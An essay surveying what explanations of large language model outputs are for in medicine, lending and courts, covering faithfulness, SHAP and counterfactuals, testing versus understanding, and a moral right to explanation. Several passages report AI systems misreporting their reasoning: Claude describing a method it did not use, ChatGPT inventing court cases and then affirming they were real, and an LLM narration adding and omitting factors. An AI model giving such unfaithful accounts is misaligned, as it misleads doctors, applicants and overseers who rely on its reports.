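# What explanations of large language model outputs are for in medicine, courts and lending

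## What counts as an explanation of an LLM's output, and what it is for

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. An explanation of its output is information that helps someone understand how the model produced the output, or judge whether to accept it. Explanations are needed most in high-risk domains such as medicine, justice and credit, where a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, liberty or livelihood. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies such explanations, usually define its goal relative to an audience, because an explanation that makes a system clear to an engineer may not help a patient.

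A loan refusal shows how much the audiences for an explanation can differ. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) describes an invented applicant who has a credit score of 580, earns $25,000 a year, owes $10,000 and has been employed for more than six years. The lender's software rejects the application, and the applicant asks why.

The developer who maintains loan software wants to know whether it refused an application for reasons that will hold up across thousands of others. If the output depended on a quirk in the wording of the form rather than, say, the credit score, there is a fault to fix. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow or overrule the output in a single case. Following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong is called appropriate reliance, and to do that the officer needs some idea of which facts counted and how certain the output is.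 The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and, if it wasn't, what would lead to a different answer next time.

*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same list for medicine. Developers need details about individual input words and the model's internal activity. Doctors need a clear rationale and an indication of how uncertain it is, while patients need plain language. Regulators, who have no equivalent in the loan example so far, need logs and reasons that someone else can reproduce.

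### Why the model does not explain itself just by answering

An LLM writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. Each computation passes through layers of small processing units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training algorithms, rather than people, adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the network comes to pick out patterns that no programmer specified.

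A lender could publish every weight in its LLM and the applicant still wouldn't learn why the model gave its output. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) compares an LLM with a points score that a clinic might use to decide whether to send a chest-pain patient for a same-day heart review. Two points are enough for a referral, and a positive test for troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) adds one, so anyone can work out whether a different test result would change the decision. An LLM's weights have no such entry for troponin. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the strategies that models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

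If a loan applicant asks an LLM why it refused the loan, the model again predicts tokens, now ones likely to follow a refusal and a question about it. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) concludes that this answer cannot describe the mechanism behind the refusal, because the model has no access to information about that mechanism when it writes. On this view, it makes no difference whether the user asks for the decision and the explanation together or one after the other.

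That conclusion looks too strong. A model that continues a conversation uses internal values computed from the earlier text, so some trace of the computation that produced the answer could in principle reach the one that produces the explanation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also trained models to describe parts of their own internals, although they agree that a model's default explanations may bear no relation to what produced its answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. The explanation comes from a separate computation, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever drove the answer.

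### Two functions and two audiences

Herrera assigns explanations two functions. The epistemic function concerns knowledge. Herrera writes that "explanation enables inquiry", as when a doctor examines how a diagnostic model reached its suggestion and argues with it. The moral function concerns decision subjects, the people a decision is about. For them, "explanation enables responsibility", because it equips them to contest a decision, have it amended, or make an informed choice to accept it. Herrera's example is again the refused borrower, who knows far less than the lender and depends on the lender for the reasons. The moral function also serves procedural justice, which is the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of its result. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a right to such an explanation.

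Herrera connects these functions to a division between audiences. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue that research on explainable AI has mixed two cultures, which they call RED and BLUE after the attacking and defending teams in computer security. RED stands for research, explore and debug. Its explanations are for developers, mostly during training, and should above all be faithful to the model and the data. BLUE takes its letters from responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics. Its explanations are for bank customers and patients, mostly once the model is in use, and should be simple and easy to understand.

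RED corresponds only loosely to the epistemic function, and BLUE to the moral one. A loan officer, for example, is not a developer, but the officer's question is about knowledge. Pairing qualities with audiences is a bigger problem. If BLUE explanations only had to be simple, a lender could satisfy a refused applicant with a clear sentence about income when something else drove the refusal, and the applicant would spend a year fixing the wrong thing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Biecek and Samek acknowledge that many applications contain both perspectives, and credit is surely one of them.

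### The forms an explanation can take

The easiest form to get is the self-explanation, the text a model generates when asked for the reasons for its own output. It takes one more question, it is in ordinary language, and the reader can ask follow-up questions.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and developers now train "reasoning" models to write a good deal of it. The model predicts its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can influence the answer, whereas a self-explanation written afterwards cannot. However, a model may write out steps towards a conclusion it would have reached without them, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, warn that it remains unclear whether the written reasoning matches what produced the output.

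Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The two most widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, can both work from the model's inputs and outputs alone. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for inputs close to the original. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It measures how much the output changes when a feature is added to the others, and averages that change over all the orders in which the features could be added. The SHAP scores add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output. In Herrera's case the credit score contributes −0.35, income −0.25, existing debt −0.15 and length of employment +0.10, so together these four features lower the output by 0.65 relative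 to the average. For an LLM, the features are usually the words of the prompt.

Scores like these can lead even someone who knows nothing about the model to suspect an error. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) imagine a LIME result in which asking for a larger loan raised the chance of approval. Most applicants would expect the opposite and suspect that something was wrong.

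A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. In Herrera's example, an income of about $43,000 would probably have brought approval. Lay readers understand such statements easily, and a lender can produce them without examining the model's internals, but a single refusal has many true counterfactuals and someone has to choose which to give the applicant. With an LLM, the figure can also come from two sources that look the same on the applicant's screen. Software can find it by rerunning the model on altered applications, which tests the model. The LLM can also write a figure when someone asks "what if I had a higher income?", which is another self-explanation.

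Some systems retrieve documents, place them in the prompt and link the answer to them. Sarkar counts these citations as true explanations because they rest on an authority outside the model. A reader can use them to check a claim against, for example, the lender's written policy, but a link does not by itself establish that the document shaped the output.

Finally, researchers can analyse a model's internals. They look for patterns of activity that represent a recognisable concept, trace how one pattern affects another, and alter a pattern to see whether the output changes. This work is slow and requires specialists, so the officer and the applicant can't use it unless somebody explains the findings to them.

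### A report about the model, or an argument about the case

Each of these forms is either a report about the model or an argument about the case. A report about the model states what caused the output, while an argument about the case gives reasons why the output is right, such as why this diagnosis fits this patient or why this loan is a bad risk. Much of the disagreement about whether LLMs "can explain themselves" comes from confusing the two. Sarkar gives the example of software that writes spreadsheet formulas on request. The user mostly needs to know what the formula does and how it works, and would gain little from an account of the language model that wrote it. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) draws a similar distinction for public-sector AI between "descriptive" explainability, which covers a system's technical workings, and "normative" explainability, which covers the norms and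 reasons behind its decisions and its use.

An explanation that reports how a model produced its output is judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it correctly describes what produced that output. Researchers commonly test faithfulness by altering the input and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies. An explanation that argues for the output is judged by whether its facts are true and support the conclusion. Plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces its reader, guarantees neither faithfulness nor a sound argument. For example, a layperson may find a medical rationale convincing because it is full of technical terms, even though a doctor would see at once that the reasoning is bad.

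When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Anthropic's model Claude describes the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. When the company's researchers examined the model's internals, they found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the total and the other calculating its last digit. Claude's explanation is a valid argument that 36 + 59 makes 95, but a false account of how Claude did the sum.

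An explanation can also be faithful but give a reason that is hard to defend. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and its explanation gives the postcode as the reason. The explanation is faithful, but few lenders would want to defend that reason in public.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes a clinical question that a model answered correctly while citing the mother's substance use and the child's congenital dysmorphic features. Cardiac anomalies, hypoparathyroidism and DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) had driven the answer instead. A doctor who checked only whether the answer was right would not have discovered this mismatch.

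*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people don't report their neural activity either when they explain a remark. They give reasons that would make sense of it, and the paper argues that an LLM's explanations are of the same kind. This is a fair description, and such reasons are all the spreadsheet user needs, but they don't help when the question is about causes. For example, a loan officer who turns someone down because of their surname might cite their income, which makes sense as a reason but didn't cause the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that people making decisions should treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reasoned.

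### Who decides, and whose reasons they are

What an explanation has to be faithful to depends on where the LLM sits, and three arrangements are common enough to need separate treatment.

In some cases, the LLM both makes the decision and explains it. Herrera sketches a lending platform where an LLM decides on applications and then cites a missed payment and heavy use of existing credit as its reasons. A faithful explanation here has to describe the LLM's own computation, which is difficult.

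In another, the LLM only puts a different system's decision into words. *DiagnoLLM* (2025) works largely in this way. A separate neural network estimates the probability of Alzheimer's disease, an attribution method picks out the five most influential features, and an LLM writes these up once for clinicians and once for patients. The LLM's internals hardly matter for faithfulness here. What matters is whether the attribution scores are right about the network and whether the prose is right about the scores. (The design blurs its own boundary a little, because it also asks the LLM for a yes or no on the diagnosis.)

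The refusal of the applicant with the score of 580 belongs here too. A machine-learning model evaluates the application and the language model narrates the SHAP values, although Herrera's heading describes this as an LLM-based loan decision. The narration departs from the SHAP values in two ways. It adds a claim that 580 falls below a minimum usually associated with approval, though the four values include no minimum, and it leaves out the $10,000 of debt, which counted against the application. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a fluent retelling can over-interpret or omit parts of a sound technical explanation, and they recommend a verification step.

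In the remaining arrangement, the LLM advises and a human decides and gives the reasons. For example, the LLM might list the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. The LLM's text is then an argument, and the reasons for the decision are the doctor's, even if the model contributed to them. Evidence that doctors use such arguments well would not show that an LLM can explain a refusal it issued on its own.

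### What the person affected can do with an explanation

A justification gives reasons meant to show that a decision, or the use of a model at all, is acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), following earlier work by Tajouri and colleagues, contrasts it with an explanation in the narrow sense, which describes how the decision was made. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, argues that justification is what people need from automated decisions, meaning they need to be shown that the result is defensible under society's rules and norms. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word for a justification of the model as a whole, covering everyone it might be used to judge. They argue that experts must show that the model is reliable, and that the public is entitled to assurance that the experts have done so.

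Recourse is the ability to obtain a different decision in future by changing something about oneself or one's application. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was correct because they would not have repaid the loan, and asks what to change so that next time the lender approves the loan and is repaid. Contestation is the demand that a decision be revoked because it was wrong. The person contesting believes they would have repaid the loan and looks for evidence that the lender misjudged them. US lenders must send a refused applicant the principal reasons in an adverse action notice, but reasons that help with recourse may be useless for contestation. For example, telling an applicant that another $18,000 of income would have led to approval does not reveal that the credit score on file belongs to somebody else.

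Huang and Grote argue that information supports contestation if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it doesn't prove the error. Their account covers fully automated decisions and leaves aside the harder case in which a person makes the final decision. An officer can misuse a sound recommendation or compensate for a poor one, so an applicant refused on an LLM's advice needs to know how the officer interpreted and used that advice as well as what produced it.

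## Arguments over whether users need to understand a model they can test

A hospital can test a diagnostic model on thousands of past patients by counting how often its outputs match the diagnoses on file. If they match often enough, it isn't obvious what a doctor would gain from also having an explanation. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues against a group of philosophers who think that good test results are enough.

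### The case for relying on tests

Alex John London, who makes the argument for medicine, starts from drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although the reason it works remains uncertain. The argument has five steps:

1. Medicine often knows that a treatment works without knowing why.
2. Theories about why treatments work have often been wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted it.
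3. Where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation.
4. Doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either, so it would be odd to hold a model to a higher standard.
5. A less accurate model misses more diseases and sends more healthy people for tests, so choosing it because it is easier to explain harms patients.

London limits the conclusion to fields where knowledge of causes is lacking. The conclusion also depends on being able to find out whether the model was right, which is only partly possible in lending. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but never learns whether the people it refused would have.

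Durán and Jongsma use the theory of knowledge to reach a similar conclusion. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer can't say why the process works. Their "computational reliabilism" adds that an algorithm can be such a process. On this view, a doctor is justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose that a reliable dosing system recommends. The system remains opaque, a problem that Durán and Jongsma acknowledge their theory "makes no attempts to solve".

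In this theory, reliability depends not only on test scores but also on formal checks, the competence of experts and sound research practice. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. It would not count as reliable even with a good score, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. These extra requirements make the theory easier to defend, but they also bring back some of the need for explanation. The experts can reject the face system because they know what information it uses. When an LLM has processed a forty-page patient record, nobody knows which lines affected the output until somebody investigates.

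Krishnan, another member of the group, argues that auditors don't need explanations to detect discrimination either, because they can compare outcomes across groups. That works if they know who belongs to which group. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues point out that developers often have no data on traits such as sexual orientation.

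London's fifth step matters only if explainable models are less accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that preferring explainable models is a "lethal prejudice". In an earlier version of the paper, they argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that this gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. An accurate model helps nobody if doctors don't use it, though one could equally conclude that the doctors should change their minds.

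### What a test score leaves out

One weakness in the comparison with drugs is that a drug trial follows what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a test on old records only shows how well a model matches those records. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This matched the records because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment protected them. A doctor who used the network to decide who could go home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger.

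A model can also do well on a test for a reason that stops holding later. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near one input, showed that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background. It would have failed on photographs of wolves on grass. A hospital could catch a fault like this by testing the model while it is in use, but only after enough mistakes have built up and someone has established the correct diagnoses.

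Buijsman's main reply is that in most high-risk settings a person makes the final decision, so a patient or applicant gets the result of a procedure in which the model is one part. In two studies, the system's accuracy would not have predicted the result. In the first, which Buijsman cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without help. With advice from a system that was 86% accurate, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. The opposite failure occurred in the second study, of 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate system chose worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

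Explanations would not necessarily have helped. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds, such as feature scores and counterfactuals, have brought little or no improvement in experiments. Participants who saw them were also no better at predicting what the system would do, so Buijsman concludes that they never understood it and that the experiments provide little evidence about the value of understanding. That may be right, but the case for the value of understanding then rests on a few studies with explanations made for the task, and on the everyday observation that people ask each other for reasons when a lot is at stake.

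Buijsman also argues that understanding a model helps people correct its mistakes. A patient or applicant who accepts every fact in a decision can still object to the reasoning, but this is hard without knowing what the reasoning was. Developers can often find a fault by looking for patterns in wrong outputs, but they may miss subtle faults.

### A worked example

Suppose a model diagnoses 10,000 patients and gets 9,500 of them right. Of the 10,000, 200 have an inherited disorder that raises a blood marker the model relies on heavily. The model correctly diagnoses 9,400 of the 9,800 patients without the disorder (96%), but only 100 of the 200 with it.

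A doctor who is treating one of those 200 patients and knows only the overall accuracy will infer a 95% chance that the output is right, when the true chance is 50%. Defenders of testing can reasonably respond that the model should be tested on this subgroup and the result published. However, someone has to think of the subgroup first, and rare subgroups provide little data. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 20 with the disorder, and 10 right answers out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Baum and colleagues note that even a thoroughly tested system can go wrong when features of a case combine in an unusual way, and no one can test every combination.

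An explanation could also distinguish between patients within the subgroup. Suppose a feature attribution faithfully shows whether each output depended mainly on the marker or on other findings, and that 90 of the 100 wrong outputs depended mainly on the marker, compared with 20 of the 100 right ones.

| What the doctor knows | Chance that the output is right (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| The model's overall accuracy | 95% |
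| The patient has the disorder, and the model's accuracy for such patients | 50% |
| The same, and the output rested on the marker | 20 of 110, or 18% |
| The same, and the output rested on other findings | 80 of 90, or 89% |
| The same, with an explanation unconnected to what produced the output | 50% |

A real doctor wouldn't have these counts, but one who knows that the disorder raises the marker can still tell which outputs to distrust. If the doctor's own diagnoses would be right for 70% of the subgroup, regardless of what the model relied on, ignoring the model gives 140 right diagnoses out of 200, and always following it gives 100. Following the model only when it relied on findings other than the marker, and otherwise using the doctor's own diagnosis, gives 157.

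That is 57 more correct diagnoses than always following the model, a small gain among 10,000 patients. If the hospital had to switch to a simpler model to get the explanation, and that model was one percentage point less accurate for the other 9,800 patients, it would make 98 more mistakes, and London would be right to oppose the switch. The argument is much weaker against an explanation added to the same model afterwards, because the model loses no accuracy.

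### Whether a simplified explanation gives understanding

An explanation added afterwards is usually an approximation, and some critics think this disqualifies it. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection. LIME, for example, describes a neural network using a simple weighted sum, which computes something quite different from the network and sometimes gives a different answer. The critics therefore regard it as a rationalization that gives users a false sense of understanding.

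Fleisher's reply relies on an account of understanding in which a person understands why something happened if they grasp an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about causal patterns, which are regular ways in which changing one thing changes another. Grasping it means accepting it and being able to use it. A loan officer who understands a refusal in this sense could work out how a higher income would have affected the output. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also treat understanding as a matter of abilities.

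Scientists gain such abilities from models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. Its predictions are roughly right over a wide range of conditions, and a student who learns it understands something new about gases. Fleisher calls such a deliberate falsehood an idealization and says it can make a model simple enough to follow, show that some factor makes no real difference, or set aside factors that do matter so that one pattern stands out. LIME does all three, for instance by giving unimportant features a weight of zero. If a simple explanation matched a neural network perfectly, people could use the explanation in place of the network.

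Fleisher accepts that simplicity alone doesn't show that an explanation is right, because anyone can invent a simple and false account. An explanation method must also make good predictions to be trusted, as a scientific model must. LIME and SHAP often differ on which features mattered, and Fleisher allows that successful uses of such methods may be rare at present. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) addresses how to tell idealizations from deceptive explanations.

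The argument does show that an approximation can sometimes give understanding. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* goes further and holds that approximations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. But physicists know when the gas law fails, while a doctor looking at a chart of LIME scores usually doesn't know when the scores are unreliable. In the worked example, the doctor could tolerate an explanation that got the marker's weight somewhat wrong, but one that wrongly set the weight to zero would be useless, and the chart would not show the error.

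The philosopher Boge, whom Herrera cites, distinguishes two kinds of opacity in neural networks, which helps to specify what the doctor needs to understand. One concerns how a network learns, meaning how training changes the function it computes. The other concerns what it has learned, meaning the features of the data that its success depends on. Researchers can reduce either kind without reducing the other. In one study, they tracked how information flowed through a network's layers during training, using patterns of dots whose meaning didn't matter. In another, they removed the information about a particle's mass from physics data and found that the network performed worse, without examining its layers.

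The doctor needs to know that the network relies on the marker, but not how the network learned. Even then, the doctor may still not know why the marker matters. London mentions a system that treated a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient would return to hospital. A doctor who knows the system learned this still doesn't know why a negative test would be linked to returning.

### Whether an LLM's own explanation counts

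LIME at least draws on how a model behaves when its inputs are altered, but a model's explanation of its own answer needn't be connected to its behaviour. Sarkar argues that such a self-explanation isn't an explanation at all, because an LLM has no access to what produced its answer. On this view, self-explanations are "outputs like any other". Sarkar proposes calling them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

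The claim about access is too strong, as the previous section argued. Even if it were true, the argument would show only that a model's self-explanation deserves no special trust, not that it is false. "Paris is the capital of France" is also an output like any other, and it is correct. Researchers have to measure whether a self-explanation matches what produced the answer, and it often doesn't. Until someone has shown a match for the model and task in question, the doctor in the worked example should put a self-explanation in the last row of the table.

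Sarkar's argument does little to weaken an LLM's reasoning about the case. If an LLM writes that a patient's disorder raises the marker, the truth of that claim doesn't depend on what happened inside the model, and the doctor can look it up. Sarkar largely agrees, and accepts that self-explanations can help people justify and evaluate an output.

A doctor who finds a flaw in an LLM's argument for its answer can't conclude that the answer is wrong, because it might be right for reasons the text doesn't mention. Even an argument with no flaws can mislead, because the LLM may have left out findings that count against its answer, and checking the statements it did make won't reveal them. Sarkar suggests that an LLM should decline to explain its own behaviour and offer arguments for and against its answer, which would make one-sidedness less likely.

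All this assumes that people check the argument against a source other than the model. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. A search of those databases would have exposed the error.

### Who answers for the decision

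Baum and colleagues base their argument for explanations on responsibility, by which they mean that it is appropriate to blame or praise someone for a decision. They rely on the widely discussed condition that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the descriptions that matter. For example, someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes a neighbour through an unforeseeable fault knows that they are turning on a light, but not that they are harming anyone.

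Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager who uses an accredited hiring system. The system recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant, because of her race and gender, and Herbert follows it. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. An explanation could change this even if the system used indirect clues to race and gender. If the explanation showed that the system gave weight to April's university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might notice that the university was a historically Black one and look more closely.

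Now suppose Herbert had ranked April among the top three applicants and the system hadn't. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which without knowing its reasons. Baum and colleagues conclude that his choice would be arbitrary whether he followed the system or his own ranking, which leaves him unable to answer for it. When he and the system agree, its recommendation is pointless because it changes nothing.

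This dilemma is oversimplified. Agreement between two fairly independent judges is a good reason for more confidence, and when they disagree, it isn't arbitrary to follow the one with the better record. Baum and colleagues concede that track records can help, but reply that the records may be equally good, or that nobody may know how to measure success. Their reply is convincing for hiring, where it is hard to establish who the best applicant was, but less so for a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm. Even for such a diagnosis, the worked example shows how a judge's overall record can be misleading about a particular patient.

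They recommend explanations that name the considerations that actually contributed to the system's decision, not "confabulations", and that say how much each one counted and whether it counted for or against. An unfaithful self-explanation could make things worse. If the system rejected April because of her race and an LLM told Herbert that she lacked experience, he would still not know that he was discriminating, and he would have a respectable reason to give her.

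### Uses that do not depend on explaining the model

Buijsman thinks that explanations good enough for these purposes don't yet exist, but doesn't conclude that hospitals and lenders should give up opaque models. In Buijsman's view, someone must be able to explain the final decision, and the models shouldn't be used where their output is nearly the same as the decision and a person merely checks it.

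Three existing designs show the alternative. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than estimating whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis by the test results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. Screening became more efficient and more sensitive. A health insurer uses software to pay claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines each remaining claim without AI assistance, so a person can always explain a refusal.

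These designs reduce the problem but don't remove it. A woman flagged only by the AI system can't find out why until the follow-up. The sepsis system influences which evidence the doctor sees, and Buijsman has to assume that doctors will keep the skill of choosing tests themselves. Buijsman also grants that if an opaque model clearly led to better final decisions, the argument from outcomes would no longer count against it. Blackman's review of the medical debate similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

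An LLM that drafts a diagnosis or recommends refusing a loan has the role that Buijsman advises against. A lender could instead let the LLM approve applications and pass the rest to an officer who doesn't see its output. The officer would still know that the LLM hadn't approved these applications, and might hold that against the applicants. The insurer tries to prevent this by presenting unapproved claims to its staff as complicated and needing human attention. The lender would also lose the LLM's advice on the difficult applications, where it probably wanted that advice most.

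## Arguments over whether people are owed an explanation

A hospital or lender that can manage without explanations may still owe one to the patient or applicant. In 2009, the Washington, D.C. school system introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and influenced decisions about whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* argues that people in the teachers' position have a moral right to an explanation.

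### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Anyone who proposes a right must show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a threat, that the alternatives protect the interest less well, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes.

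The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", the ability of people to represent their interests when an institution makes its rules, plan their lives to meet those rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things. The officers who arrest him don't know the charge, he never learns the rules of the court, and a year later the authorities execute him.

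Vredenburgh thinks the interest is important enough to support a right in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and nobody knows all the relevant rules and facts. Those in charge can therefore abuse their power or misjudge what others need. That matters less if people can go elsewhere, but they can't opt out of the criminal courts, and many can't do without credit. Punishment is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to obey the law, and competition for something scarce is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out what counts.

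Opacity threatens this interest. A welfare office that keeps paper files can be as opaque as a neural network, so for Vredenburgh the right to an explanation covers both.

One could accept all this and still think that people need evidence of wrongdoing rather than explanations. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. No one explained the rejections, but his father, a retired lawyer, used the test result to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies by asking what would have happened if Kyle's father hadn't been a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. They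 need to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant. This is a good reply, but it also supports giving people lawyers.

### What the right would give people

Vredenburgh's right to explanation entitles a refused applicant to two kinds of explanation, both based on the institution's rules. One gives the rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case. The other gives the rule and what generally causes the results it rewards, such as the habits that make people likely to repay a loan. The right does not cover an account of what happened inside the software.

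Vredenburgh asks for so little because she thinks tailoring explanations to each person would cost decision-makers too much. Without tailoring, a detailed explanation may be accurate but too hard for most people to use, while a simple one may leave out what they need. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules, together with experts who help people use it for free. Indiana lost such experts when it automated part of its welfare system. Before then, people whose denial notice said "failure to cooperate" could call a caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing.

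A general description of how software works can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used software that checked for welfare fraud by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when they claimed benefits. The software would calculate an income of $1,000 for every fortnight and show that they had claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see why their own debt notices were wrong.

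In the Australian case, someone had written the rule down. An LLM that reads loan applications follows no written rule of this kind, even if its prompt contains the lender's policy. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking whether its outputs match those of the opaque one on new cases, but there may be no simple model that matches an LLM closely. If there isn't, and the stakes are high, the right to an explanation rules out imposing harms or distributing entitlements through an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to meet its rules. More abstract explanations are acceptable when the decision distributes benefits. Vredenburgh notes that US law treats credit as an entitlement in this respect, so the stricter requirement would apply to a lender's LLM.

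Vredenburgh's free experts would also need more than the explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied explanations for a bank's automated decisions. Most of the expert participants said the explanations did not help them understand the decision and were unsuitable for assessing whether it was lawful. Vredenburgh's experts would at least see many people's cases and could look for patterns.

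### A true explanation of a bad decision

Even a perfect explanation of a decision can leave open whether the decision was right. When the pandemic stopped many British school examinations in 2020, an automated calculation set the grades instead. It took each school's expected performance into account, which lowered the grades of students at weaker schools. An official could have told a strong student at such a school, fully and truthfully, how the calculation produced her grade, and she would still have had good reason to ask why other pupils' results should count against her.

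Tajouri and colleagues' distinction between explanation and justification applies here, because describing how a decision was made cannot establish that its standards were the right ones. A decision might also be defensible on grounds that played no part in it, as when a lender that refuses people by postcode turns down someone who could never have repaid.

Some writers conclude that institutions should justify their decisions and not worry much about explaining them. But a lender that only has to provide a justification can look for respectable reasons after refusing a loan, and an LLM can write them in seconds. Applicants need to know the actual basis of a decision before they can demand a justification for it. Vredenburgh's explanations of rules partly combine explanation and justification, because they give the institution's reasons as well as the rule. Those reasons don't have to be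 ones that every citizen should accept, so the student would have received something definite to argue against, but not necessarily a good answer.

### An argument from trust

Kim and Routledge base the right on consent in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. People who give a company their data agree to some use of it, and their consent is only as good as the explanation they got beforehand. With machine learning, that explanation is bound to be incomplete, because the company can't predict how its system will use the data or what it will infer.

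Kim and Routledge treat consent as an ongoing relationship. A company that asks for consent invites people to trust it in matters that neither side can foresee, much as someone making a promise does. It should give them grounds for that trust, for example by committing to explain itself afterwards. Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People whom the company has harmed or wronged can demand a "remedial" explanation. Others whose data it uses can demand an "updating" explanation, so that they can decide whether to go on trusting it. The model for the second right is a patient who agreed to an operation and can later veto unforeseen research on the removed tissue.

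Kim and Routledge's main example of a remedial explanation is the case of Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple Card in 2019. Her husband's credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Without a specific explanation, she couldn't tell what had gone wrong or who should correct it. Kim and Routledge add that a genuine apology includes an explanation.

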